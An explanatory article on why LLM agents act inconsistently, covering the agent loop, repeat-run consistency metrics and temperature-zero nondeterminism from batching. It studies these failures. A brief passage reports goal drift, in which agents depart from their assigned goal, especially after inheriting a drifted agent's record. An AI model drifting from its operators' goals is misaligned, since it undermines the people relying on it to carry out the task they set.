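# Why LLM agents behave inconsistently: failures of memory, observation and action choice, and how to trace them

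## What are the parts of an LLM agent, and what counts as inconsistent behaviour?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that software runs in a loop so that it can take actions. The model takes in text, or text and images, and produces more text, one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. The software turns some of that text into actions, such as sending an email, editing a file or clicking on a web page, then carries them out and feeds the results back to the model for the next step. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, do research and operate ordinary computer programs. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

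LLM agents behave less consistently than most software. An agent may handle the same task differently on two occasions, take an action that contradicts a fact it has just stated, or drift from its instructions over a long run. Explaining any of these inconsistencies requires understanding what happens in a single turn of the agent's loop.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose that a shop uses an agent to keep its shelves stocked. Each morning the agent receives a stock count and any messages from suppliers, and it can place an order, write a note or wait until the next day. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, a study of web agents, write one turn of such a loop as four steps:

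$$x_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t)$$
$$h_t = u(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$
$$a_t = \pi(h_t, x_t)$$
$$\mathcal{E}_{t+1} = f_{\mathrm{env}}(\mathcal{E}_t, a_t)$$

The observation $o_t$ is whatever the environment returns at step $t$, in this case the stock count and the messages. Encoding turns it into tokens, $x_t$. The update rule $u$ combines the tokens with the memory left from the previous step, $h_{t-1}$, to give the current memory, $h_t$. The policy $\pi$ then uses the memory and the new observation to select an action, $a_t$. The action changes the environment from $\mathcal{E}_t$ to $\mathcal{E}_{t+1}$, here by adding a line to the supplier's order book, and the environment returns the next observation, $o_{t+1}$. An observation normally shows only part of the environment. The shop's agent sees a supplier's email but not the supplier's warehouse.

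The model does some of this work, and the scaffold, the code around the model, does the rest. Encoding starts in the scaffold, where a programmer has decided whether the model receives a supplier's web page as raw code, stripped text or a screenshot. The model then interprets the tokens. The scaffold does most of the memory updating by appending new messages, dropping old ones and searching for stored notes, although the model often writes the notes. The policy is essentially the model, plus scaffold code that converts "order 20 boxes" into a request the supplier's system accepts. The environment is outside both the model and the scaffold.

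This division matters when deciding what caused a failure. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test of "an agent" measures the scaffold and the model together. If two shops ran stock agents on the same model with different scaffolds, one agent could be reliable and the other unreliable.

A real scaffold can be quite small. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending-machine business. At each iteration, the scaffold gave the model the most recent part of the history, 30,000 tokens in most experiments. It also offered tools to read, write and delete entries in a scratchpad, a table of named values, and a database that finds texts by similarity of meaning. The business tools were email, a search engine, a stock list, and a sub-agent that filled the machine and collected the cash.

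### Context, memory store, activations and probes

The context is the text and images that the model receives at a given step. It holds the instructions, the tool descriptions, earlier messages and the latest observation. The model has no other information except general knowledge from training. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, stress that the model is stateless, so it keeps no record from one call to the next. An agent's continuity comes from text that the scaffold puts back into the context, and if that text is incomplete or altered, the agent can lose or reverse an earlier decision. The context also has a maximum length, and when a run approaches it, the scaffold has to discard text or replace the history with a summary.

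The memory store consists of records outside the context, such as a file of notes or a database. A record has no effect until the scaffold brings it back into the context, so the store is useful only if both writing and retrieval work. In Backlund and Petersson's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day's business to its scratchpad and never retrieved it, though they note that the writing may still have helped the model reason. In the notation above, $h_t$ covers both the context and the memory store. Aghzal and colleagues also count the knowledge fixed in the model's weights as long-term memory, but this differs from a memory store because the agent cannot write to it during a run.

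Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes the context. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a long list of numbers for it. These numbers sometimes carry recognisable information, though nobody designed them to be legible. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect that information. Researchers collect activations from many steps where they already know what the probe should output, fit the classifier to some of them and test it on the rest.

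Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a small maze drawn in text. The agent had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. Separate probes read the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. On maze states not used to fit them, and before the model began to reason, the probes were right about the key and the door every time. They identified the agent's exact cell in only 34.8% of cases but came within one cell in 95.5%. The perfect score for the key is not very surprising, because the prompt stated whether the agent had it. A successful probe shows that information is available in the activations, but not whether the model uses it to choose its action.

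### Three kinds of inconsistency

The word "inconsistent" covers at least three patterns of behaviour, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One kind of inconsistency is different behaviour on identical runs. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, put 200 questions to agents built on four models, ten times each, and found an average of 2.3 to 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs, depending on the model. The measured variation depends on what counts as the same action. In agents that call software tools, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports an average score of 0.87 for choosing the same tools in the same order, but only 0.69 for giving those tools the same arguments. For example, an agent that orders stock in every run, but asks for 20 boxes in some runs and 35 in others, is consistent in its choice of tool but not in the arguments it gives.

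An agent can behave consistently from run to run and still be wrong, as it would if it double-ordered every Thursday. Mehta found that on 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, agents followed at most two paths across ten runs but got the answer wrong in most of them.

An agent can also act against its own beliefs, and a single run can reveal this. "Belief" is shorthand here and does not imply consciousness. A stated belief is text the model has produced, such as "20 boxes arrive on Friday". A represented belief is information that a probe can read from the model's activations. The knowing-doing gap is a mismatch between either kind of belief and what the agent then does. Okcu and colleagues describe three moves in which the agent walked into a wall although the model, when asked, correctly reported that the way was blocked. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases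 do not show how common the behaviour is. The reports also came from separate queries to the model, not from the reasoning that led to the move, so they are somewhat indirect evidence of what information the model had available when it chose.

In the remaining pattern, an agent departs over time from its instructions or earlier decisions. One form is goal drift, which *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal its original instructions specified. Drift seems to depend a good deal on what the agent's context contains. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent models running a simulated hedge fund held firmly to the goal of maximising profit when pressured to abandon it, but often drifted when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted.

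An agent can have a good reason to change a decision. If the shop's agent chooses the cheaper supplier on Monday but uses the more expensive one on Wednesday, the switch is inconsistent only if no new price, message or instruction explains it.

The same mistake can fit all of these descriptions. An agent may place a needless order in three runs out of ten, and that order may contradict what the model has just written and undo a decision from two days before. Establishing the variation requires repeating the run. Comparing the action with the text or activations at that step reveals the contradiction, and comparing different steps of the same run reveals the reversal.

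### What makes an action irrational

An irrational action is one that is worse for the agent's assigned goal than another available action, judged by the information the agent already had. Let $U$ be a score for how well things turn out by the standard of the assigned goal, and $I_t$ the information the agent has at step $t$. The action $a_t$ is irrational if some other available action $a'$ satisfies

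$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a', I_t] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid a_t, I_t],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value. The definition does not require the agent to want anything. The people who set the task supply the goal, and the comparison is between actions.

In the shop example, the shop needs 20 boxes for the weekend and has already ordered them. Using invented figures, suppose each surplus box spoils and costs the shop £5, while each missing box loses it £10 in sales. Suppose also that one confirmed order in twenty fails to arrive, and that a second order would certainly arrive. Leaving the order alone has an expected loss of 0.05 × 20 × £10, or £10. Ordering again has an expected loss of 0.95 × 20 × £5, or £95. Reordering would have the lower expected loss only if the chance of a failed delivery were above one in three. Even if the lorry then breaks down and the shelves are empty on Saturday,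 leaving the order alone was the rational action, because the agent had no information about the lorry.

The definition refers to the assigned goal because an agent's choices can be consistent with one another without serving that goal. Economists have tests for this kind of consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies them to language models, but acknowledges that a model can satisfy every axiom of expected-utility theory while its implied preferences are arbitrary. A stock agent whose orders consistently favour an overflowing storeroom would pass. The belief-action gap that Okcu and colleagues calculate has a similar limit. They infer the agent's values from its own choices, so their measure shows how well an action fits those inferred values and the beliefs read by the probes, but does not directly show how well the action serves the task.

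The other half of the definition, the information the agent already had, is hard to apply. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tests an agent that orders stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks, during which ports become congested and suppliers falter without the agent seeing it directly. The paper compares the agent with a reference policy, a program that calculates probabilities from the same weekly observations and has no access to the hidden facts. Comparing the agent with a policy that could see those facts would not show whether it was unaware of a problem or knew and failed to act. The paper discloses that its comparison is still not fully even, because the program has the exact probabilities that govern the simulated world, whereas the agent gets a description in words. Part of any shortfall could therefore still be due to a lack of knowledge.

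### The double order

On Tuesday the shop's agent orders 20 boxes for delivery on Friday and saves a note of the order. On Thursday it orders 20 more. Demand has not changed, nobody has given new instructions, and on Friday 40 boxes arrive. The duplicate could have come about in several ways, among them these:

| What happened on Thursday | What the context contained | Function that failed | A plausible repair |
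|---|---|---|---|
| The scaffold did not retrieve the note | Low stock and no sign of an order | Memory | Fix the search, or insert all open orders into the context every morning |
| The model took "scheduled" to mean "cancelled" | The correct status of the order | Observation | Present the status more plainly, or have the model restate it for checking |
| The model had both facts right, the order and its status, and reordered anyway | The correct status, and perhaps a correct statement of it by the model | Action choice | Block duplicate orders in the scaffold, or change the model's training or instructions |

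The shop sees the same 40 boxes in each case, but the fix depends on the cause. A better search doesn't help an agent that already has the note in its context, and a clearer status label doesn't help if the label was never there. Deb and Krishnan make the same distinction between improving how an agent infers the state of the world and improving how it acts on that inference. A trace that preserves the exact context from Thursday would at least show whether the note was in it.

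The missing note also shows that the definition of an irrational action is ambiguous, because it can be applied to the model or to the whole agent. The model made a sensible choice given its context, which showed low stock and no existing order. But the agent includes the scaffold as well as the model, and its memory store did contain the order, so the duplicate was irrational for the agent as a whole.

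Some of the runs that Backlund and Petersson recorded went wrong because the agent forgot orders or misinterpreted delivery schedules. In one case, it treated goods as delivered before they had arrived. In the most profitable run, the agent bought new products when it could have refilled the machine from its own storeroom. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these runs are evidence that such errors occur, but not of how often current agents make them.

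Memory, observation and action choice are functions, and they need not correspond to separate components. An agent can also be divided in other ways. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) adds an explicit belief state between perception and planning, and sorts errors into reasoning, execution, perception, memorisation and communication. In a working agent, one call to the model may recall the order from earlier in the context, interpret its status and choose the next action, with no visible boundary between these steps. The misread status and the knowing reorder both happen inside such a call. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the text may show which error occurred, but if it writes only the new order, the two look identical from outside.

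## How much does an agent's behaviour vary when the same task is repeated?

Repeating a task shows whether an agent's mistake recurs, even if the agent's output does not show why it made the mistake. The shop's agent might place its needless second order in one run out of ten, or in all ten. Researchers have repeated tasks with agents that answer questions, serve airline customers, use office tools and repair software.

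### Measuring whether the outcome repeats

Let $p$ be the probability that an agent succeeds on a particular task. Researchers estimate it by running the task several times and taking the share of successes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define outcome consistency as an average over $T$ tasks:

$$C_{\mathrm{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

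The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure result, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of success. This variance peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5. Dividing it by 0.25 and subtracting the result from one gives $1 - 4p(1-p)$, which equals $(2p-1)^2$. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An earlier preprint misstated this calculation, so scores quoted from it may not be comparable.

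Two other common measures are pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs, and pass^k, the chance that all $k$ runs succeed. If the runs are independent,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

Suppose the shop's agent handles the morning order correctly with probability 0.8. Its outcome consistency is $0.6^2$, or 0.36. Over five runs, pass@5 is $1 - 0.2^5$, which is above 0.999, and pass^5 is $0.8^5$, or about 0.33. Over five days, the agent will almost certainly get the order right at least once, but it has only about a one-in-three chance of getting it right every day.

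Average accuracy hides this difference. Both agents below succeed in 80% of their runs on ten tasks:

| | Always succeeds on eight tasks, always fails on two | Succeeds 80% of the time on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | above 0.999 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The agent in the middle column is easier to work with, because the shop can give the two failing tasks to a person.

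With only five runs per task, an agent that succeeds half the time on each task has an average outcome consistency of 0.2, not 0, because chance alone produces some lopsided results. The score also depends on accuracy. An agent that is right 95% of the time overall cannot score below 0.81, and neither can one that is right 5% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of raw accuracy, but that is only loosely true of outcome consistency.

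### Measuring whether the actions repeat

Two runs can reach the same outcome by different routes. To compare the mix of actions, Rabanser and colleagues work out what proportion of each run consists of each kind of action. If $P$ and $Q$ are the proportions in two runs and $M$ is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}.$$

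The difference between two runs' proportions of each kind of action is scored 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when the runs share no kind of action. The order of actions is compared using edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Each measure is averaged over all pairs of runs, and the average is subtracted from 1, so a higher score means more consistency.

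Suppose the shop's agent checks the stock, reads its email and places an order in one run, but reads its email before checking the stock in another. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so the mix scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions among three actions, so the order scores 0.33. If the second run had kept the first run's order but read the email twice, the mix would score 0.98 and the order 0.75.

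For any pair of runs, the order score defined this way cannot exceed the mix score, because the edits that turn one run into the other must also remove any difference in the mix. Agents will therefore tend to score higher on mix than on order, and only the size of the gap is informative.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that earlier researchers had verified as free of errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. Temperature controls the randomness in choosing each token. The team set it to zero where possible,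 so the remaining variation came largely from numerical effects in the computation.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Overall reliability averages an agent's consistency, its robustness to faults and rewording, and how well its stated confidence predicts its success. Confidence estimates improved noticeably in recent models, but consistency improved little, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Cost and computing effort also varied between runs, especially on GAIA.

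The team suggests that results differ between the benchmarks because τ-bench has a structured set of actions, while GAIA sends agents onto the open web, where more can go wrong. They add that difficulty and test design may also contribute. They tested only one scaffold on each benchmark, so the results describe those combinations of model and scaffold. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

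Agents repeated the same types of action more reliably than the order of those actions. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and attribute it to unstable planning, though some of the gap is built into the measures. The gap is fairly small for GPT-5.2, which scored 0.857 for the mix of action types and 0.754 for their order, according to *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a results page from the same Princeton research group. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap on similar measures, 0.970 against 0.584, when a coding agent built on GPT-5-mini had to fetch its bug reports from a separate issue tracker. That gap is harder to attribute to the measures alone, though they compared runs under changed conditions as well as identical ones.

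Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs. Smaller models probably also score as consistent partly because they fail the same tasks repeatedly. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives this small model from early 2024 an accuracy of 20.5% but an outcome consistency of 0.761. GPT-5.2 had a similar consistency, 0.795, with an accuracy of 60.3%. Both accuracy figures fit three runs per task, not the five that the paper describes. If there were three, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven of the 26 tasks and failed every run on at least 16.

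For most models, outcome consistency either rose or fell steadily across GAIA's three difficulty levels as tasks became harder. It might have been expected to dip on medium tasks instead, because success is most uncertain there. The models that became more consistent on hard tasks were probably failing them consistently.

People also rarely word a request the same way twice. To test the effect of this, the team had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real messages. They divided accuracy on the rewordings by accuracy on the originals and capped the ratio at one. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. An airline request leads to a narrow set of valid tool calls however the customer words it, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can start a different web search.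 Surprisingly, casual wording caused more trouble than timeouts and error messages, which most models handled well. Because of the cap, though, random variation can only lower the score, and a small drop on 26 tasks means little.

Raj and colleagues reworded tasks from other benchmarks and found fairly high agreement in outcomes, between 0.75 and 0.90. Agreement fell when they changed the task's environment instead of its wording. When they moved the bug reports to the issue tracker, an agent built on Kimi-K2 had an outcome agreement of 0.605 and solved only about a quarter of the tasks.

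### Where repeated runs diverge

Mehta's study of question-answering agents used a simpler setting. The agents had three tools, to search for a document, retrieve it and submit an answer, and each question required combining facts from more than one document. The latest version covers 8,000 runs, compared with 3,000 in the first, at a temperature of 0.7. The last two columns of this table compare questions on which a model's ten runs followed at most two distinct sequences of actions with those on which they followed four or more:

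| Model | Distinct sequences in ten runs | Overall accuracy | Accuracy with at most two sequences | Accuracy with four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% |

Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama was less accurate on the questions where its runs diverged early, at 71.7% compared with 85.8% on the others. Mehta concludes that the first search largely determines the path of a run. But agreement at the second step was a poor predictor of whether the most common answer was right, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.60. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than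 guessing.

The tool-calling study, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, also found that runs diverge early. Six models attempted 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and scheduling a meeting, ten times each at a temperature of 1.0. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. In 60% of cases, the first difference appeared within the first two tool calls, and the paper recommends monitoring just those two. But even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so the first two made up most of a typical run.

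The wording of the task affected the arguments more than the choice of model did. The argument score was 0.52 for vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?" and 0.72 for more specific tasks. Argument scores did not differ to a statistically significant degree between models. For repeating the sequence of tools, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.71, while the other five models scored between 0.87 and 0.92.

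Variation of this size can change how models rank. Mehta simulated 10,000 evaluations by drawing one run per question for each model, and 29.3% of them ranked the four models differently from the full data. A single benchmark run is therefore weak evidence of which model is better when their scores are close.

### Does agreement between runs mean that the answer is right?

In Mehta's data, accuracy was 18 to 45 percentage points higher on the questions where a model's runs were consistent. Similarly, in the tool-calling study, 90.2% of runs were correct when the score for repeating the tool sequence was 0.90 or more, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. If agreement were a reliable sign of correctness, it would be useful because an operator can check it without knowing the right answer.

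Difficulty is an obvious confounder, because a hard question can make an agent both inconsistent and wrong. To test this, Mehta grouped questions by the average accuracy of all four models. On the 132 easy questions, the advantage of consistent runs shrank to 16.5 points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, and it disappeared for Claude. When Mehta controlled statistically for difficulty across all the questions, consistency was clearly associated with accuracy for Gemini, weakly for GPT-5 and Llama, and not at all for Claude. Mehta points out that Claude was consistent and correct on most questions, which left little variation to analyse. The control is imperfect because each model's own accuracy counts towards the difficulty rating.

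On hard questions, consistent runs were often wrong. In 61 combinations of a model and a hard question, the runs followed at most two paths, and in 52 of these the most common answer was marked wrong. A single annotator judged about 30% of the 52 to be scoring errors, such as a failure to match "Pasek and Paul" with "Pasek & Paul", which leaves roughly 36 genuine mistakes. A high error rate was partly inevitable, because a question counted as hard only if the models averaged below 40% on it. With more lenient scoring, consistent runs were still 9 to 16 percentage points more accurate than inconsistent ones on these questions. But an operator who relied on agreement alone would have accepted all of the roughly 36 mistakes.

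Agreement between runs is more useful for deciding when to withhold an answer than for correcting it. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed on it, accuracy rose to between 87% and 88% for three of the four models, but 38% to 46% of questions went unanswered. The fourth, Gemini, gained only about one point. Taking the majority answer from three runs added at most two points for any model, because the runs often made the same error. Agreement still predicted correctness better than the models' own confidence ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74 against 0.48 to 0.55 in tests on three models. Disagreement between runs is therefore a moderately good warning of error, but agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right.

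### When every run makes the same mistake

Coding agents provide the clearest evidence of consistent error. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 50 real bug reports from five Python projects, with five runs per bug at a temperature of 0.5. Each project's tests determined whether the agent's proposed code change, or patch, fixed the bug. The five runs tended to either all succeed or all fail.

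GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, but only 44% of its runs passed the tests. On 19 of the 50 bugs, all five of its patches failed. The same happened on 33 bugs for Llama 4 Maverick, seven for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and four for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mehta calls this "silent semantic failure", because nothing crashes and every run appears complete. These bugs accounted for 80% of Llama's failed runs and 68% of GPT-5's.

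In one example, the software silently converted a user's data to a different type, and the correct fix was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude left the conversion in place and added a warning about it. GPT-5 made the same error of interpretation five times. An operator who checked only whether the runs agreed would have missed the error.

Repeating a task helps less when an agent tends to fail on the same tasks each time. If GPT-5 had a 44% chance of success on every bug, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 82% of the time. The actual rate was 58%, because its failures were concentrated on the same bugs. Eight of the 50 bugs went unsolved by every model in every run.

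Mehta argues that the agents were repeating the same wrong fix, since failed patches for the same bug were much more alike than patches for different bugs. This is weak evidence, because any two attempts at the same bug are likely to edit the same part of the code. The failed patches scored only 0.18 to 0.39 out of 1 on text overlap, the most literal measure, so many were far from identical. Examples like Claude's warning support the idea of a repeated misreading more than these averages do.

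Mehta asked the agents to explain the bug before editing, which might help if misreading is the cause. Claude's success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8%, and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. Requiring GPT-5 to write a failing test first reduced the number of bugs with five failed patches from 19 to 16, but did not raise its overall success rate.

Consistent failure can also have a fairly simple cause, and it is easier to diagnose than occasional failure. When Raj and colleagues changed the required output format from JSON to XML, the Kimi-K2 agent's accuracy fell to 0.1%. It kept producing XML with mismatched tags and missing brackets, though the same function calls worked in JSON.

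### When variation is harmless

Variation between runs matters only if it changes how well the agent achieves its goal, or if someone needs the process itself to be repeatable. The order in which the shop's agent reads its email and checks the stock usually makes no difference, but whether it orders 20 boxes or 35 does.

The tool-calling study describes variation in arguments as benign because the argument score was not significantly correlated with success (0.12, compared with 0.32 for the tool sequence). But with around a hundred combinations of model and task, a measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value of nearly 0.3, so the study cannot show that arguments matter less. It also scored only selected arguments, such as the recipient of an email or the date of a meeting. Many of the differences were probably trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores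 capitalisation. Differences in amounts of money are more serious. When Rabanser and colleagues checked τ-bench runs for rule violations, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind.

The coding study has a better example of harmless variation. Claude had the highest success rate, 65%, and its number of steps varied least from run to run, yet its patches were the least alike of any model's, with an average similarity of 0.13. (The paper's text describes Claude's patches as the most consistent, but its figures show the opposite.) A bug can have several correct fixes, so an agent that finds a different one each time is no less useful if they all pass the tests.

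Researchers disagree about how much early differences matter. Raj and colleagues treat them as less serious than late ones, because an agent often begins by gathering information, which it can do in any order. Mehta found that Llama was less accurate when its runs diverged early, which suggests that a poor first search can lead to a wrong answer. Both may be right, since an early difference does little damage if the agent still finds the information it needs.

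Variation can be useful when there is a reliable way to choose between attempts. Claude's success rate on the coding tasks rises from 65% to 74% if only one of three attempts has to succeed, and a programmer with a good test suite can pick out the patch that works. Rabanser and colleagues add that a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time. But they also point out that an agent's work is harder to audit when its steps keep changing, even if the result is always right.

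## Why can the same input lead to different actions?

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary at each step of its output, and software then picks one, usually with some randomness. If two tokens with similar scores lead to different actions, the same input can produce either action.

### From scores to a tool call

Researchers call the scores logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

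$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high temperature spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give an invented example of a customer-service agent handling a refund dispute. For simplicity, they treat each action as a single token:

| Next action | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
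|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

To sample a token, the software divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then draws a pseudo-random number and takes the token whose segment contains it. It adds that token to the context, the model computes new logits, and this repeats until the output is complete. The scaffold then parses the text into a tool name and arguments. A few different tokens can change the action considerably. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a database query selects records marked "active" in one run, and "active" or "pending" in another.

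Now suppose that the shop's agent is choosing between "order" and "wait", that no other token has a realistic chance, and that the logit for "order" is 0.1 higher. Only the difference matters, so the probability of ordering is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.1/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the agent orders 52.5% of the time and waits 47.5% of the time. At 0.1, it orders 73% of the time. Two runs at a temperature of 1 would make the same choice only about half the time. If each run contained three choices this close, two runs would agree on all three about one time in eight.

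The tie can occur before the action itself. If the model writes out its reasoning first, a close choice between two words in that reasoning can determine which action it takes. By the time the model reaches the tool call, one action may already be much more probable than the others.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy decoding. This removes the random draw, but rounding can still make the logits differ slightly between runs.

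Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Suppose the limit is three digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which the computer rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes changes in the order of addition to the number of requests the server is handling. It argues that the common explanation, that the many parts of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for running a language model. When the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was bit-for-bit identical.

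A server usually processes several users' requests together, in a batch. Its arithmetic routines, called kernels, add up long lists of numbers for each request. When the batch is large, each processor core can compute whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split one sum among several cores and combine the partial results. This is faster, but it changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Users cannot see how many other requests are in the batch, so the resulting variation looks random to them.

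The effect on a logit is tiny and usually makes no difference. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the top two logits, and let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the changes that rounding makes to the first and second. The second token overtakes the first when

$$\delta_2 - \delta_1 > \Delta.$$

If the top two logits differ by 0.02, a fall of 0.01 in the first and a rise of 0.02 in the second are enough to reverse their order. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) studied the same condition in a model run at different numerical precisions, and found that the gap between the top tokens mattered more than the amount of error accumulated inside the model.

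Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at a temperature of zero. The 1,000 completions, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct versions, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the completions matched until token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". Those eight can account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have diverged again later. When the company used batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

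Later measurements suggest that such flips are rare for any one token but common over a whole output. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, tested five open-weight models and found that batching changed the chosen token at 0.3% to 1.3% of positions. If the rate were 1% and positions were independent, 72% of 128-token outputs would contain a flip. Khan and R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, found a similar share in a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Processing prompts in batches of four instead of one at a time changed 69% of outputs of up to 128 tokens, while repeating the one-at-a-time runs changed none. They also tried two other ways of running the model that should have been mathematically equivalent. In all three comparisons, outputs first differed only where the top two logits were within 0.375 of each other, which was true of only about 11% of positions.

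Agents can also vary at temperature zero. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compared 180 pairs of tool-using runs. The raw output was identical in 100 pairs, and 43 of the other 80 differed from the first step. The paper describes the differences as consistent with floating-point effects but did not test for them. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), two temperature-zero runs of a coding agent produced the same reasoning for 93 tokens before diverging.

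Output can be made more repeatable, but with some loss of speed or accuracy. In a separate speed test by Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller model took 26 seconds to complete 1,000 requests with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that a single request that needs repeatable output forces its whole batch onto the slower kernels, and reports that this cut throughput by 56% in a test. Chu and colleagues reduced the slowdown by rechecking only the near ties. Llama-3.1-8B's output became fully repeatable with 18.6% of tokens rechecked, but a model trained for long reasoning needed checks on about half. Nagisettygari (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, instead trained a model to leave wider gaps between its top tokens, which reduced flips by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage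 points.

Rounding hardly matters for an agent that samples at a temperature of 1. If rounding narrowed the shop agent's gap from 0.1 to 0.08, the chance of ordering would fall from 52.5% to 52.0%. Some operators cannot turn sampling off. *AgentFairBench* (2026) used a hosted client that had no temperature setting. It compared the client's output with that of a local model set to a temperature of zero, and estimated that the hosted models sampled at roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

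### Inputs that differ only on the surface

Inputs that look equivalent to an operator can still give the model different tokens. This happens when someone rewords a request or when the scaffold lists its tools differently. How the tools are listed can affect which one the model chooses, even when the request is word for word the same.

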